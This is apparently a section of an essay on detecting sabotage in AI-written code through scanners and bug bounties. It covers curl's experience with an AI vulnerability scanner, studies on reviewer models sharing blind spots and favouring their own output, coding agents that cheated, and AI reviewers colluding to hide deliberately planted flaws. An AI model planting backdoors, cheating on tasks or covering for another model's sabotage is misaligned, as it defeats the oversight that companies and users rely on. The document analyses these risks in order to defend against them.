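A search of everything a model wrote would have to rely mostly on AI, and curl offers an example of how well current scanners do on code that experts have examined for decades. In September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It was the first flaw the team had rated high severity since October 2023, and Anthropic reported it more than seven months after the team stopped paying for reports.

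Curl then joined the scanner's programme, in which Anthropic regularly checks important open-source projects. On 5 November the project received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Most came with a way to reproduce the problem, and many with a suggested fix. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts on the 45 reported vulnerabilities.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
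|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not even a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner was good at finding faults but poor at assessing their severity. About 91% of its findings were real faults, compared with roughly 60% of the reports curl received earlier in the year. But the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was lower than usual, partly because curl had become stricter about what counts as one. Most of the faults had never caused users problems, and Stenberg was considering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

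Aisle, a security company that also uses AI to search curl, sorted its findings before sending them. In September it sent 160 other problems it had found while looking for vulnerabilities, and labelled them as not being vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 25 September 2026 says that most were genuine bugs and many came with patches, so the maintainers could fix them whenever they liked. If Aisle had labelled them as vulnerabilities, they would have taken up weeks of the security team's time.

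If an AI scanner found 41 real faults in a company's agent-written code, someone would have to decide which were worth investigating as possible sabotage. A bounty hunter who does this well earns her reward even if the scanner did all the searching.

Finding vulnerabilities in curl doesn't show that these scanners would catch sabotage. Nobody knows how many flaws curl contains, so the five confirmed vulnerabilities could be most of what was left or a small fraction. A saboteur can also choose a kind of flaw that reviewers tend to miss, and skill at finding one kind may not carry over to another. The fuzzers that found most planted bugs, for example, found no real ones.

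In the finding that was completely wrong, the scanner reported curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A further problem is that hunters can't recognise sabotage that doesn't crash anything unless they know what the program is supposed to do.

A fair test would have skilled people plant subtle flaws in a private copy of a project like curl and run the same scanner on it. DARPA's contest did something close to this, but many of its planted flaws were the kind that crash a program.

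### Can hunters use the model that wrote the code?

Many hunters rely on the same few models that companies use to write their software, and a model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to produce. *The End of Code Review* strongly supports AI reviewers but acknowledges this risk, and recommends using several different models. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found a related weakness when models wrote their own security hints before programming, because the hints couldn't cover flaws that the model failed to anticipate.

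Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether two reviews find more errors when the second comes from a different model. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of work, apparently by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. A third were code and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors on average (about 64 of 150). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7% (about 85).

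Part of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone. A small, cheap Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so a different model helps only if it is also capable. The errors were planted, and Claude might be worse at finding mistakes it makes naturally.

Models from different companies still share many blind spots. Song cites a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The mistakes of larger and more accurate models were more alike. A payer therefore can't assume that hunters using three different models are searching independently.

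An AI hunter might also favour its own model's code, noticing a flaw but dismissing it as a reasonable choice. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models are no fairer, and sometimes less fair, when judging their own work. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own everyday tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None met the standard it expects of employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work.

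Yet models can report faults in their own work when asked a specific question. In Ghosh's study, a separate copy of Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged whether the coding agents had cheated. It caught all 55 cheats, 47 of them by Sonnet itself, and flagged only 5 of 202 honest runs. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested also recognised most of their own security flaws. The cheats in Ghosh's study were easy to see for anyone looking for them, so this is evidence against blatant favouritism but doesn't show that a model would find its own well-chosen sabotage.

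Collusion would be more serious than a blind spot, because a model that planted a flaw on purpose might also choose not to report it when reviewing the code. The evidence that AI agents can collude comes mostly from other settings, such as the market experiment, and it doesn't show how often a reviewer would protect a coding agent. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe earlier work on a partial remedy, in which a weaker but more trusted model checks a stronger model's code. In that work, far fewer backdoors got through than with simpler precautions, but some still did.

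If a company relies on one AI model to check all its code, any sabotage that model doesn't report gets through. An open bounty reduces this risk because a single hunter using a different model can report the sabotage. Hunters also have a financial reason to try different models, since duplicate reports usually earn nothing.
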